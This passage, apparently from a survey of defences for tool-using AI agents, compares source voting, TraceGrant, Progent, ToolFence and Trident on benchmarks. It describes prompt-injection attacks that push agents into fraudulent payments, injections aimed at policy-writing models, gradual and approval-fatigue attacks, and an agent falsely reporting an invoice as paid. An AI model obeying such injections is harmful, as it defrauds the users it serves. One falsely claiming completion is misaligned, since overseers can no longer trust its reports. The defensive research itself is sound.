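A value with a single source can't pass either rule safely. If that source might be corrupt, nothing else in the evidence shows whether the value is true. Pandey and colleagues prove that such a value needs a trusted anchor outside the attacker's reach. For an account number, they use a list of approved suppliers and the bank's check that the name matches the account.

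The researchers tested five models on payments, with 80 runs per model and five documents for each payment. In 54 of each model's runs, one document contained an injection. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted every injection, while agents based on the other four models made the fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of the attacked runs. With voting, no fraudulent payment went through, and the software withheld at most 4% of payments when there was no attack.

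Few real facts have five independent sources. At most about 15% of the sanctions listings mentioned earlier had even three. Of 450 software packages, 16% appeared to have three separate records of where their code came from. In every case, two of the three records depended on GitHub, so none of the packages had three independent sources. The test also relied on one model to read all the documents, and a flaw in that model could corrupt every vote.

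Agreement between sources can't settle the bank's request for a code, because only the bank decides whether it needs one. The system also fixes the type of action from the user's request before it reads any evidence, so voting can only fill in the values. Voting would be more useful for Ana's account number, provided the number also appeared in a purchase order and in the firm's record of an earlier payment.

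### Contracts with open slots

A user can authorise an action without knowing all its details, as in "send the report to the project's owner". Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, turn each request into a contract before the agent reads any outside content. A model writes the contract, which has four parts:

- the actions the agent may take, with their limits
- the steps it must complete
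- the sources that may supply each missing value
- the results that count as completion

Software checks the contract for gaps and contradictions, and nothing the agent reads later can change the contract. In the example, the contract leaves the recipient blank, to be filled only from a particular search of the firm's workspace. If the agent proposes an address from anywhere else, the software reports what evidence is missing so that the agent can look for it. If the proposed action isn't in the contract, the software refuses it.

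After each action, the software compares what the tool did with what the software had authorised. It accepts the agent's claim to have finished only when every required step has a verified result. This would catch an agent that reported Ana's invoice as paid while the bank was still waiting for a code.

On AgentDojo with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, TraceGrant completed 80.7% of tasks without an attack, compared with 85.3% for the undefended agent. None of the 949 attacks succeeded against TraceGrant, compared with 9.6% against the undefended agent. In the same tests, CaMeL completed 75.3% of tasks, about twice the rate that Hempel and colleagues found with other models. Results can evidently differ as much between teams' setups as between defences.

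Whether the agent can submit the bank's code depends on the contract. A model with knowledge of how banks work might include a step for entering a code and a slot that only the bank's message can fill. Without these, the agent is allowed to read the message but not to submit the code. The contract can't change during the task, so the payment stops. Liao, Wang and colleagues didn't test TraceGrant on AgentDyn, where this would happen often.

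An attacker who can't add a step to the task can still supply false data to an existing one, for example with a forged invoice. The security guarantee depends on the fields used as evidence being authentic.

### Permissions that change during the run

Progent goes further by changing the agent's permissions based on what it reads. After the agent reads the bank's page, the model that writes the policy could add permission to open the bank's message. But this model also reads tool results, so an attacker can use an injection to ask it for a permission.

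The evidence on how serious this is remains mixed. *AutoDojo* rewrote attacks against five defences that had stopped nearly all the standard attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, and the rewritten attacks weakened every defence except Progent. *Trident* (2026), which presents a competing defence, used tasks where the injection sits inside the content the agent has to follow, and one of its four styles of injection addresses the policy writer directly. Across four models, 7.0% to 41.8% of these attacks succeeded against Progent when a simulated user approved every policy change, which is the default in Progent's own tests. Even if the user had rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, 5.8% to 11.9% would have succeeded.

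DRIFT's validator must make a similar choice when the bank asks for a code. It can approve the departure from the plan, but an attacker can try to make a harmful departure look just as natural.

In *ToolFence*, a tool's output can prompt a request for a new permission and supply values for the action, but it can't grant the permission. A model first converts the user's request into permissions without seeing any outside content. Each permission specifies a tool, a type of effect, a number of uses and which source may supply each argument. For Ana's invoice, the amount and account number could come from the tool that reads her email, and the agent could pay once. When the agent needs a step that no permission covers, it submits the exact call to a separate model for review. If the reviewer approves, the software adds a permission for that call, and the agent must propose the call again.

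In one of *ToolFence*'s motivating examples, a website sends a login code to the user's mailbox. The reviewer could approve opening the message and entering the code because logging in requires both. Permissions can also tie a code to one transaction, so a code for one order can't confirm another. The paper doesn't report results on AgentDyn, so how often the reviewer approves such steps is unknown.

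With Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero, while task completion without an attack fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. It did worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks that build up to a harmful step through a series of legitimate ones, where 29.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 76.3% without a defence. An attacker can't write the permission but can influence the call that the reviewer sees, and a gradual attack may make that call look necessary.

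### Trident: limiting what the planner can learn

Trident, from November 2026, lets outside content influence the plan but limits how much. It divides the agent's work among three models:

- The planner chooses the actions but never reads untrusted text.
- The data model reads untrusted text but can't use tools.
- The policy model writes the rules for the task from the user's request, the administrator's rules and the tool descriptions.

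The planner gets information about untrusted text only by querying the data model, much as in FIDES. Software outside the models counts the number of bits each answer can carry against an influence budget, β. A choice among three suppliers, for example, uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Free text, such as a drafted reply, uses none because the planner never receives it. A separate feedback budget, σ, covers the information the planner gets from whether its calls succeed or fail. Each call uses 1 bit of σ if its outcome could depend on hidden data.

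The budgets limit how many different courses of action an attacker can cause. Suppose the planner asks whether an email contains an invoice and which of three suppliers sent it. There are 2 × 3 = 6 possible pairs of answers, and the charge is 1 + 1.58 = 2.58 bits. Since 2^2.58 is about 6, the charge counts the possibilities exactly. If the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and the models' random choices stay fixed, the planner's behaviour depends only on what it learns. The attacker can therefore produce at most

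2^(β + σ)

different sequences of visible steps. The researchers proved this and checked the proof in Lean. With both budgets at zero, the attacker can't change the sequence at all.

This limit is loose in practice. The median run on the paper's benchmark used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even 24 bits allow about 17 million sequences, and one of them could be harmful. The rules about which actions the agent may take therefore matter more than the number of bits.

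Those rules have two main layers. The administrator's root policy applies to every task, and neither the user nor the agent can override it. The policy model writes a narrower policy for each task before the agent reads any outside content. This narrower policy can include templates from the administrator, such as "one payment of at most $5,000 to an account in the supplier records". The software fills in the account from those records during the task, so an email can influence which supplier gets paid but can't introduce a new account number. If a call passes the root policy but not the task's policy, the software asks the user about that exact call.

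### The bank's code under Trident

Trident could handle the code as follows:

1. The planner asks the data model whether the bank's page shows "paid", "refused" or "code needed". The answer costs about 1.58 bits.
2. The planner requests the newest message from the bank, and the data model extracts the code. The code stays hidden, so reading it costs no influence bits.
3. The planner proposes entering the hidden code on the bank's page.
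4. The software allows the call if the task's policy includes a template for it. Otherwise it asks the user, provided that the root policy permits the call.

Someone who could alter the text on the bank's page might produce a false "code needed". The agent would then submit a code unnecessarily, but the template would send it only to the bank. If the root policy limits outgoing mail to known contacts, the software would refuse, without asking anyone, to forward the mailbox to a stranger.

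An attacker can still write a false amount into an invoice, and the software will accept it if it is below the limit. A single answer can also select a harmful action that the policy allows. Trident also does not prevent a misleading summary, because that attack needs no tool call.

### Trident's results

The researchers built a benchmark called ReplanInject, with 45 tasks such as handling a caterer's email about a team event. In 43 of them, the injection is inside content that determines part of the plan. The table shows runs under attack. To compare systems, the researchers approved every request, including those for the attacker's actions.

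| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent | Tasks completed, Trident | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 35.4% | 54.2% | 68.1% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.9% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 12.9% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23.3% | 33.9% | 55.2% | 62.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.1% | 68.7% | 74.2% | 26.0% | 3.9% |

If the user had rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no attack on this benchmark would have succeeded. CaMeL also let no attacks through, but with GPT-4.1 it completed only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 of the 1,215 runs, its policy blocked a call because it depended on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from the attacker. CaMeL's fixed plan therefore explains only part of its difficulty with such tasks.

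The researchers set the budgets too high to stop anything, so the protection in these results came from hiding text, the policies and the simulated user. When the researchers replayed the GPT-4.1 runs with a limit of 32 bits on each budget, completion fell from 54.2% to 49.0% and attack success from 4.1% to 3.1%. The budgets would need to be much tighter to provide strong protection by themselves, and many tasks would then fail.

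Trident was weakest when the content determined which actions to take, completing 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs on the 18 tasks of this type. On three other tasks, the user had told the agent to follow a document, and 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks succeeded if the user approved everything. No policy can reliably separate the user's wishes from the attacker's in that case, because the user has delegated the choice to the document.

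Better models might recover some of the lost tasks. The researchers read 48 failed runs and found that the planner had chosen a wrong record, value or tool in 27 of them. Only one run failed because the planner needed text that Trident had hidden.

In one comparison, with Sonnet 4.5 and a user who approved every request, FIDES completed 75.2% of attacked runs and Trident completed 64.4%. But FIDES made more requests, 1.46 per run against Trident's 1.18. FIDES's planner also read untrusted text in most runs, after which the user's review was the only protection. When both systems could use at most one approval, Trident completed slightly more runs, 57.3% against 54.7%.

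The researchers also tried to exhaust the user's attention with an injection that split the attacker's action into eight separate requests, but the number of approval requests hardly changed, at 0.92 per run compared with 0.91 for the ordinary attacks. A more effective attack presented the attacker's value as a correction to something the user had asked for, and it succeeded in 10.0% of runs when the user approved everything. The approval request showed the attacker's value, but a user expecting that payment could easily approve it.

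Trident cost $0.10 to $0.24 per run on ReplanInject, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for an undefended agent. Most of its approval requests concerned the user's own task, and only 5.7% to 8.8% showed an attacker's action. With at most one approval per run, it completed 48.1% to 59.2% of the attacked runs, compared with 54.2% to 74.2% with unlimited approvals. A scheduled job with nobody available to approve requests would complete even fewer.
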